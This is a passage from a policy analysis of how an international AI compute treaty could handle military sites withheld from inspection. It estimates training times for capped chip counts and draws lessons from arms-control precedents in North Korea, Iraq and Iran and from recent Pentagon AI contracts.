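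In the last phase, a country with 200 such units had to accept up to 30 inspections a year. Up to 23% of those, or about seven, could be challenge inspections of places it had not declared. No single country could carry out more than half of the inspections another had to accept each year. A defense ministry therefore knew in advance the most inspections it could face in a year, both in total and from any one rival.

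Inside a base, escorts could cover individual items and close off "sensitive points", which had to be as few and as small as possible. But they had to declare whether a closed place contained any tanks or other weapons subject to limits. If it did, they had to give the number and satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. Inspectors had no right to enter a building whose only doors were two meters wide or less, presumably because a tank could not fit through them. Countries could not refuse to open a declared site. They could refuse a challenge inspection, but then had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons subject to limits.

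An AI agreement could adopt the duty to declare what is in a closed place. Escorts could keep inspectors out of a hall but would have to tell them how many chips it held. Narrow doors would not show that a hall had no AI chips, because a server with eight of them fits through an ordinary office door.

Quotas are a weaker tool for AI. If inspectors picked 15% of sites at random each year, a site where a firm was cheating would have a 44% chance of going uninspected for five years. That may be acceptable for a hidden tank regiment, which is likely to be there for years, but a large training run can be over in days. Governments may also struggle to agree on a number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in the test ban talks of early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

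### How quickly withheld chips could train a model

A cap is easier to judge with a formula for training time:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵)

The formula assumes that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. An H100's maximum is about twice that with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that makes training faster, and a real run gets perhaps half the maximum. With 16-bit numbers, the maximum is about 10¹⁵, so a run takes twice as long. Scher and colleagues make the same assumptions when they estimate training costs.

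| Withheld H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 90 days | 25 years |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |

The smaller figure, 10²⁴ operations, is the level above which MIRI's draft bans training. A military with 5,000 withheld chips could exceed it in under three days. The draft also bans further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations, which the same chips could reach in under six hours. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take them almost eight months of doing nothing else, so they look much less threatening at that level.

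The same formula gives the cap needed for a given limit on the size of a run. To keep a military from finishing a run of 10²⁴ operations within a year, the agreement could let it withhold only about 32 H100-equivalents, or four ordinary AI servers. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the cap would be about 3,200.

Either cap might leave a military with too few chips to run finished models at the scale it wants. Suppose an intelligence service gives 10,000 analysts an AI agent each, and one H100-equivalent can run ten agents at once. The service would need 1,000 chips, about 30 times the stricter cap. Giving agents to 100,000 people across the defense ministry would take 10,000 chips, three times the looser cap, and those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same chips can train models and run them, so a cap low enough to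 rule out training would also restrict everyday use.

The slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centers could ease the conflict. If a military had 10,000 chips in groups of 128, with connections too slow to train across groups, each group would need 25 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The agreement could then allow a much larger total of withheld compute. Slow links would not help with a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which one group could reach in three months. Someone would also have to check the wiring, perhaps before the military moved in, and trust that nobody changed it later.

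A cap on training does not restrict the military's use of models that were trained elsewhere. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing while they answer, with no new training run. A training cap would therefore do little to reassure a state that mainly feared what a rival's army would do with AI.

### Eight ways to limit withheld compute

Governments and researchers have already suggested most of the possible terms for limiting AI compute, though usually for other purposes. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, was an export control unrelated to military inspections. According to the law firm Steptoe, it limited a middle group of countries to 50,000 chips each. It would also have required some large American cloud companies to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the most trusted countries and no more than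 7% in any one middle-group country. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025.

| Limit | Where the idea comes from | What other states would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in chips | The AI Diffusion Rule | Only the ceiling, unless the state must also declare what it has |
| Cap as a share of national compute | The AI Diffusion Rule's company limits | The country's total compute |
| Declared total, secret use | Paragraph 14; usage reports proposed by Belfield | How many chips the military has |
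| Ban on large training runs | MIRI's draft, which covers everyone | Nothing directly |
| Separate buildings | The test ban's closed areas; advice from Harack and colleagues | Where the military's chips are |
| Perimeter and power monitoring | The test ban; several AI proposals | The hall's size and its busy hours |
| Time limits | Paragraph 14 | When the military wants extra compute |
| Review by a panel | Daley, for a narrower purpose | The state's reasons, but only to the panel |

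#### Caps, totals and bans

Inspectors could in principle check a cap measured in chips without entering a classified hall. They would count the chips delivered to the country and subtract those they had found in open data centers. The remainder would be withheld, broken or smuggled out. This would require a very accurate count of deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch used public sources, and a treaty with compulsory registers should do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so a discrepancy of 5,000 or even 50,000 would be hard to notice. A government could also rent chips in another country, where they would not count against its cap unless the agreement assigned them to the user.

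The state would report how many chips its military has but keep their use secret, as paragraph 14 allows for submarine fuel. Inspectors would then have a number to test, and if the reports were honest, a sudden military buildup would not surprise a rival. Belfield describes a method that might help to check the reports, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. In a withheld hall, though, the chips may lawfully be busy with something secret, so a late answer proves little. At best the method could confirm that the declared chips exist.

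A ban on large training runs would apply to the military's chips even though nobody could inspect them. By itself, the ban is only a promise, like the one a state makes under paragraph 14 not to turn submarine fuel into weapons. It may still matter inside the government, because lawyers could object to an illegal project and staff would have a specific violation to report. The ban would be more effective combined with a cap on the number of chips. A military with 3,200 chips would have to stop all its other AI work for a year to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and its own analysts would notice the interruption.

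#### Keeping military chips apart

When commercial and military chips share a building, inspectors who come to check the commercial chips may see the military ones, and a security officer can use the military chips as a reason to keep inspectors out altogether. Harack and colleagues therefore advise keeping AI chips away from sensitive sites.

An agreement could exempt from inspection only buildings that contain nothing but classified work. That would stop a firm with 100,000 chips on a campus from using 20,000 military chips to keep inspectors out of the whole campus. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It draft raises a stricter possibility, a treaty that would forbid states to treat AI data centers as military facilities at all.

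Separation has drawbacks for the military. A separate building would need its own power supply, cooling and staff, and would be easier for an enemy to find and bomb than a locked room in an ordinary data center. The military also could not quietly borrow commercial chips in a crisis. Separation alone would not reassure the other side either. The test ban's 20-meter gap works because inspectors can walk through it, but a fiber-optic cable can cross the same gap and join the two buildings into one training cluster. Inspectors would need to examine every cable that left the withheld building, or at least those that ran to the open one.

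Perimeter monitoring works well with separation. Under the test ban treaty, inspectors work up to the edge of a closed site, and for AI the most useful thing to inspect there is the power line. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rate of 10 megawatts for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a military allowed 5,000 would need a connection of about 5 megawatts. An agreement could limit the size of that connection, which inspectors could check at the fence. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include power monitoring, as a way to find hidden facilities.

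Metering electricity could fail if the military had generators inside the fence. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a fixed power limit would let a military's computing capacity grow with each generation of chips. And the amount of electricity the chips use is a poor guide to whether they are training a model or running one. More sensitive equipment might detect the difference, but it would raise the same security questions as the third view.

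#### Time limits and panels

With a time limit, a state would have to renew its exemption or lose it. The Pentagon's procedure for nuclear sites lets an exclusion last indefinitely, while paragraph 14 ends the exemption when the material returns to peaceful use. A rule for AI might let a government withhold extra chips during a war or a specific project, after which they would be subject to inspection again.

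The agreement could also give each military a yearly budget of chip-days, which would limit chips and time together. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.16 million chip-days by the formula above. A budget of 500,000 chip-days would let a military use 5,000 chips for 100 days or 50,000 chips for ten days, but it would not be enough to finish such a run in one year. The military could still save the partly trained model, continue under the next year's budget, and finish the run in the third year.

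Withheld chips are harder to check on their return than submarine fuel. Inspectors can weigh returned nuclear material and measure its composition to see whether any is missing, but a returned chip looks the same whatever it was used for. Under a time limit, inspectors could not detect a violation afterwards unless the chip had kept a trustworthy log. The limit would also give rivals useful intelligence, since a request for more chips could be an early sign of a military operation.

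A panel could judge whether a state really needed what it asked to withhold. Daley suggests an "appropriately cleared or jointly trusted panel" for sensitive tests of how well verification methods work, with public conclusions and secret details. Having such a panel review exemptions would extend that idea. States would find it harder to label a commercial hall as military, because they would have to defend the label. But American officials claimed the right to use the nuclear exclusion without explaining it to anyone, and paragraph 14 keeps even the IAEA from judging the military activity. The argument over AUKUS shows how quickly governments can start to disagree about who the reviewers should be. A Chinese and an American member might each approve their own side's requests and block the other's. A more limited panel could check only that the state had followed the procedure and stayed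 within its total.

### Equal caps or equal shares

Negotiators could give every state the same number of withheld chips or the same percentage of its own total. The choice matters a great deal if one side has far more computing than the other. Take two hypothetical rivals, one with 10 million H100-equivalents and the other with 1 million:

| Rule | Country with 10 million | Country with 1 million |
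|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 50,000 | 50,000 chips, 0.5% of its total | 50,000 chips, 5% of its total |
| Equal share of 5% | 500,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
| Equal share of 0.5% | 50,000 chips | 5,000 chips |

Under the equal cap, either military could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. Under the 5% share, the larger country could finish it in 2.3 days. If the larger country cut the share to 0.5% to make its own allowance safer, the smaller country would get a tenth as many secret chips and probably would not sign.

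The argument for equal caps is that the danger of a secret training run depends on its size, not on what else the country owns. Each side would also face the same worst case. The country with more chips could object that it would give up a lead while its rival gave up little, and that because its military does more with AI, it would have to open far more of that work to inspection.

Equal percentage shares would preserve the leading country's advantage, so they would appeal to that country. A country that doubled its civilian data centers would also double its secret allowance. Even a small percentage can be a large amount of compute. The allowance is only as accurate as the count of the country's total compute. A cap gives a government a reason to hide chips, and a percentage share also gives it a reason to exaggerate its total, for instance by counting old or broken chips.

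The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a precedent for equal caps. The Warsaw Pact had many more tanks than NATO when negotiations began, so a ceiling of 20,000 for each bloc forced it to destroy more. The Soviet leadership accepted this, which suggests that a side with more of something will sometimes agree to equal limits. But the Soviet Union was poor and overstretched and wanted to cut its army anyway, and the country with the most AI chips is not in that position. By the time the treaty took effect in 1992, the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and its former members had to divide its allowance among themselves. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

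The AI Diffusion Rule mixed caps with exceptions. Steptoe reports that a country in the middle tier could have doubled its cap of 50,000 chips by making an agreement with Washington, and that some licenses would not have counted toward the cap. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more generously. Allies who considered themselves special cases would probably ask for similar exceptions to any cap on military compute.

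One compromise would be an equal cap for routine use plus a small share on top, up to a fixed maximum. No precedent here settles the numbers, which would depend on whether the parties feared a rival's lead in military AI more than they feared any secret training run, including their own.

### Why any cap goes stale

A cap on chips limits computing power, but the parties care about what the resulting models can do. Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year, so Scher and colleagues expect the size of a cluster that inspectors must watch to shrink just as fast. A cap of 3,200 chips set to block a particular kind of model would have to fall to about 1,060 after one year, 350 after two, 120 after three and 13 after five.

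Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. If an army's researchers made such a discovery and kept it secret, other states would keep trusting a cap that no longer protected them.

A cap measured in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips, because a chip ten times as fast uses ten times as much of the allowance. A cap on the number of chips would loosen with each new generation. Neither cap accounts for better algorithms.

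Smaller caps are also harder to police. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden facilities to become unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, a state that secretly built a second hall as large as its permitted one would run a fair risk of discovery, but under a cap of 350, the second hall could be a few racks in an office basement.

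The parties could write regular reductions into the agreement or meet every year to set a new limit. Better algorithms might make the cuts easier to accept, since they often let a military do the same work with fewer chips. But a military would be reluctant to settle for the same work while rivals and private companies moved on to better models. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms so that the limit could fall more slowly, and would check compliance through interviews and intelligence gathering. A government that accepted this approach to keep foreigners out of its data centers would have little reason to let them question its researchers.

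## How have withheld sites weakened verification?

A cap on withheld compute makes sense only if an agreement can survive having a few sites that inspectors never see. Earlier agreements offer some evidence, and the best-documented refusals of access are those of North Korea, Iraq and Iran. All three had a duty to admit inspectors, and other governments already suspected them of cheating, so they are a poor guide to how an honest state would use a lawful exclusion. But the refusals show in detail what inspectors lose when a site is closed to them.

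### What a closed site costs inspectors

Inspectors who cannot enter a site have to infer what it holds from national totals. Suppose a country declares a million H100-equivalents, 50,000 of them in a closed military hall. Inspectors count 950,000 in open data centers and check the declared total against delivery records, which may be off by 3%, or 30,000. The closed hall could then hold anywhere from 20,000 to 80,000. The military could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks with 80,000, but would need about two months with 20,000.

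A cheat also knows in advance where inspectors cannot go, and can move forbidden work there.

Inspectors compare what they see with earlier records, so a gap in those records can leave them unable to say what changed, even after they return. A state that may close a site at any time can wait to do so until inspectors ask to see it. The Pentagon's rules allow the United States to exclude a nuclear site after declaring it. Other governments may then claim the same right, as India did after Congress let the president refuse chemical inspections.

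### North Korea's two sites at Yongbyon, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first report to the IAEA, it declared a small amount of plutonium, less than 100 grams according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). North Korea said it had separated all of it from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

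Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and the waste left over from making it, and by July 1992 they had found that the two did not match. Director General Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that they were like two gloves from different pairs (IAEA 1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

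The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. American satellite images showed two likely waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear center. IAEA officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a single-storey building with military equipment inside. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

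North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and non-nuclear and that the agency was relying on third-party information. The IAEA replied that a military label could not exempt a site if the agency had reason to think it relevant, and it offered to protect the military aspects of both sites. On February 9, 1993, Blix formally demanded a "special inspection", the first time a director general had done so for an undeclared site. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

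On April 1, the IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its agreement, mainly by denying access, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. Under an exclusion like the American one, denying access would not have been a breach, and the board would probably have made only the second finding.

The dispute ended in a compromise that did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had made. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor so hastily and haphazardly that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, which might have shown the amount. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its main plants in exchange for two new reactors and fuel oil. The deal postponed inspection of the two sites until much of the reactor project was complete, at least five years later. According to Fischer, the United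 States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium already existed if it could stop production of more. American critics said the deal would encourage other states to follow North Korea's example.

The freeze covered only named facilities. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, explains that inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002 and could also check an unfinished reactor at Taechon, but had no authority to look elsewhere. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the inspectors had to leave. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Verification at the frozen plants had worked as designed, but the dispute that ended it was about places the inspectors could not visit.

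### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites, 1996–98

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it complied. According to the US Department of Defense paper *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, UNSCOM had essentially concluded by 1995 that Iraq had met every requirement except the one on biological weapons. In August 1995 Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then made admissions that embarrassed Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman.

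UNSCOM turned to investigating how Iraq had hidden things. The Special Republican Guard, which ran the concealment, also protected the regime, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq therefore had a believable security reason to keep foreigners out of the buildings that most interested inspectors. Iraq blocked visits in March and June 1996. It turned away another team on June 13, after the Security Council had passed a resolution demanding access, according to *UNSCOM*, the United Nations' chronology of the inspections.

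On June 22, Ekéus and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed on special procedures for "sensitive sites". Iraq would open every site, and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekéus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the procedures guaranteed inspections of these sites, with some delay. In the American paper's less favorable account, Ekéus thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply.

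Within a month of the agreement, Iraq turned back a team because the road it wanted to use crossed a "presidential area", The Independent reported in July 1996. The following June, Iraq denied access to three more sites, and Aziz defended its position by citing concerns about "sovereignty or national security". Iraq often applied the presidential label to places that UNSCOM had just asked to inspect, so inspectors could not know which sites were off limits until they tried to enter.

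A later agreement replaced the loosely defined label with a list of sites. *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* (Diamond and Leklem) reports that in February 1998, with American air strikes possibly days away, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached a deal with Aziz that opened eight named presidential sites. Twenty senior diplomats accompanied the experts on the first visits, from March 26 to April 2 (United Nations, 1998). In March UNSCOM also entered Iraq's Ministry of Defense for the first time, according to the Arms Control Association.

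Iraq said that samples of air, soil, water and leaves from the presidential sites had revealed nothing. UNSCOM's leaders agreed that Iraq had cooperated on those visits, but that April they also reported "virtually no progress" over six months in verifying disarmament, according to Inter Press Service. The visits followed a standoff of about three months, so finding nothing in April would be weak evidence of what the sites held in November.

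The Washington Institute predicted more obstruction because the new agreement repeated the 1996 promise to respect Iraq's security concerns. The UN withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and none returned until November 2002. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed most of them in 1991.

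Losing access misled outsiders twice, in opposite directions. Before the 1995 defection, UNSCOM believed too much of what Iraq declared. Later, with no inspectors in the country, Western governments took Iraq's past refusals as a sign that it still had weapons, when it no longer did. An honest military that closes a computing hall to inspectors could face the second problem, because its rivals might plan for a secret training run that never took place.

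### Iran, from Parchin to the bombed sites

Parchin is a military complex about 30 kilometers southeast of Tehran. IAEA inspectors visited some of its buildings in 2005, while Iran was voluntarily following the Additional Protocol. Iran did so from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015).

In 2012 the agency asked to see another building at Parchin, where it suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran refused, saying the complex was an ordinary military site. Satellite images then showed demolition and earthmoving around the building. In September 2015, after Iran had signed a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, Iranian staff took samples there under IAEA monitoring. In December the agency reported that Iran's building work had seriously undermined the agency's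 ability to verify what had happened. The board closed the inquiry that month without a full answer.

A second building in the complex, Taleghan 2, shows how much and how little satellites can tell. Israel reportedly bombed it in October 2024. The Jerusalem Post describes images of what followed:

- In October 2025 the frame of a new structure stood on the site.
- In November it had what looked like a metal roof.
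- By mid-December a cover hid part of it.
- By mid-February 2026 what experts call a concrete shell hid all of it.

Before the cover went on, analysts saw a cylinder about 36 meters long and 12 meters across, according to Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* identifies it as a possible containment vessel, but the analysts said that images alone could not fully settle what it was. The United States later bombed the site too. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* reported that by September 2026 Iran was rebuilding it with more blast protection. Outlook India's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes* also says that the purpose of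 the visible repairs is unclear.

Iran has done more damage to verification by closing sites it had already declared. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the strikes, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency has been unable to verify this stock since the bombing. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began.

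Western governments told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). If Iran presented 440.9 kilograms, inspectors would still have to work out whether it was the same material and whether Iran had enriched more in the meantime. In the latest quarter, they had entered only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

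Iran has given an unusual reason for withholding sites. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on November 29 that the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026). *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Eslami also said the suspension was a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy. Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the IAEA to keep its data confidential.

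In June 2026, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's chief said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). As of late November, they had not resumed at the bombed sites. The locations of Iran's main plants were public long before the strikes, so the bombing does not show that inspectors helped the attackers. But a defense ministry deciding whether to declare a computing hall will notice that Iran declared its enrichment plants and they were later bombed.

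### Whether intelligence made up for lost access

In each case, inspectors learned where to look from intelligence. Satellites detected the camouflaged sites in North Korea, a defection exposed Iraq's false declarations, and images showed the work at Parchin. Intelligence was much less useful for establishing what was inside. It did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had, whether Iraq still had weapons, or what the cylinder at Taleghan 2 was for. Sampling gave the strongest evidence, but it required access. Inspectors could use samples to show that North Korea's account was false because they had already been inside the plant where the plutonium came from.

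Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that older IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. The system that combines those safeguards with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. It relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, but it also makes it much easier for inspectors to follow them up on the ground. This suggests that intelligence and access work best together, though some cheating may have gone undetected.

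Governments that supply tips choose what to share and may have their own motives. North Korea cited the foreign origin of the satellite images as grounds for refusing a visit. An AI inspectorate that acted on American tips about China, or Chinese tips about the United States, would probably face the same objection.

Repairing a weak system also takes time. Iraq's nuclear violations came to light in 1991, but the IAEA's board did not set up a committee to negotiate the Additional Protocol until 1996 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). AI developers could train several generations of models in that time.

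### Missile treaties that left factories closed

Some agreements worked well while sensitive sites stayed shut. Under the first American and Soviet missile limits, in the 1970s, neither side sent inspectors, and each used satellites to count the other's missiles and launchers. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

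The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty added inspectors but kept them out of missile factories. Up to 30 Americans lived near a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched its gates around the clock, while a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and went on making a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the Americans used an X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart without seeing the production line. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and gate monitoring continued until 2001.

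This worked because the treaty limited a large object that had to leave by the gate. Inspectors could also visit missile bases and the places where each side destroyed its weapons, so the closed factory was one gap in otherwise fairly complete access. Both governments had the same obligations, and each had to move its missiles where satellites or inspectors might see them before bringing them into service. The treaty later failed. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. By then the inspections had been over for more than a decade, and although intelligence agencies had detected the violation, Russia had not stopped.

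### What carries over to data centers

Outsiders can find large data centers and estimate their size, as they can with missile factories. Inspectors at the gate of a closed hall could also watch chips go in. Five thousand H100s come in about 625 servers weighing roughly 80 tonnes in total, so a military would struggle to sneak them past inspectors who checked every truck. Gate monitoring might therefore be a workable way to enforce a cap on withheld chips.

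Inspecting what leaves a site would do little to enforce a limit on AI training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte. It fits on a drive smaller than a finger, or it could stay in the data center for the military to use there. The sensors that researchers want to put on data cables are the nearest equivalent to the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Inspectors at the gate could use the X-ray machine immediately, but the sensors would require the operator to hand over matching records later.

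A training run leaves evidence in its electricity use. At about one kilowatt per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses some 28 gigawatt-hours, which an outside meter could record. But while the chemical signature of the waste at Yongbyon contradicted North Korea's story, a total on an electricity meter would not distinguish training from everyday use.

A gap in inspections like the one in Iran would probably do more harm at a data center, because inspectors there could not tell from a chip what it had computed. Inspectors who return to Iran may still find and weigh the missing uranium.

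Negotiators could still avoid some of the problems that withheld sites caused for verification in Iraq and Iran. They could require each state to name its closed halls when it joins, as the 1998 deal on presidential sites did, and forbid it to add a hall once another party has asked to inspect it. Inspectors could count the chips in each hall before it closed, so they would still have a verified count if the state then refused them access for a long time. These rules would not reveal a forbidden run in a hall that was on the list from the start.

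The three cases cannot show how often that would happen, because they became famous after sampling, a defector or a satellite image had exposed a problem. There is hardly any record of states that kept a few sites closed and broke no rules, or of any that cheated at a closed site and went undetected.

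## How far could defense contracts shield an AI developer?

The sites that North Korea, Iraq and Iran closed to inspectors belonged to governments. In the United States, private firms supply the AI models that the military uses on its classified networks, so an exclusion for that work would have to specify how much of a company it covers. How much it hid would depend on whether it covered a single job, a building or the whole firm.

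### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop AI agents for national security work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The military had begun using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude ran on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir, so a developer's model can reach a classified network inside another company's product.

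The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract records and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four firms agreed to exchange information with the military. The Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, partly to guide how they develop their models. The firms would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Some sensitive military information may therefore be in a developer's ordinary offices rather than on classified servers.

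OpenAI has published the most about its classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military uses its models only through the cloud, with none installed on devices in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the models and can update it. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers also take part. The agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new one. A contract amendment dated February 27, 2026, which The Intercept obtained, lets OpenAI place engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's whole section on "System Oversight".

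On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which holds secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains. Some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts that day.

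Most military staff use AI on a different system. GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, had more than 1.3 million users within five months. It added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Its models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon uses the chips behind the portal, but they do no classified work.

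Anthropic is on neither list. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other firms' models, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

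Neither OpenAI's terms nor the Pentagon's May announcement names a data center or gives a number of chips, so an inspector would learn little from them about the buildings involved. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the eight contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use" (Warren 2026).

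### Three readings of the Pentagon's wording

The Pentagon wrote its instruction on the national security exclusion for nuclear inspections, and nobody has applied it to an AI agreement, so what follows is a thought experiment. But officials drafting an AI exclusion would probably start from existing wording, and the instruction can be read in more than one way.

A hypothetical developer has 400,000 H100-equivalents, split equally among four sites. One site has a classified area with 5,000 of them, where the military runs a copy of the firm's model. The other 395,000 train and run commercial models.

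| What the rule protects | Chips withheld | Share of the firm's total | What inspectors could still visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military activities | 5,000 | 1.25% | All four sites, except the classified area |
| Any site with military work | 100,000 | 25% | Three sites |
| Any firm the Pentagon funds or uses | 400,000 | 100% | Nothing |

The chips withheld under the narrowest rule would take 231 days to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Those withheld under the site rule would take less than 12 days, and all the firm's chips together would take less than three.

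#### Activities

The narrow reading relies on the instruction's definition of an activity of direct national security significance. The activity has to be that of a part of the Defense Department, such as the Army or a defense agency. A military job on the 5,000 chips would qualify, but training a chatbot for the public would not, even if the Army later bought it.

Keeping the exclusion to 5,000 chips is hard because the exclusion also protects information associated with the activity, classified or not. Suppose inspectors know from delivery records that the firm sent 100,000 chips to the site. If they count 95,000 in the open part, they can infer that the classified part holds the other 5,000. A security officer who considered that number secret could use this as a reason to stop the count in the open halls too. An agreement could avoid this by requiring each state to declare how many chips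 it withholds, as some versions of the fourth view do.

#### Sites

The site reading comes from the Department of Defense's rule on places near or linked to a defense site. Whether the rule covers the other 95,000 chips depends on how separate the classified servers are from them. If the classified servers are in a separate building with its own entrance, power supply and network, escorts can take inspectors through the rest of the campus. If they are in a locked cage in the middle of a shared hall, under cables that also serve commercial racks, the case for closing the hall to inspectors is stronger.

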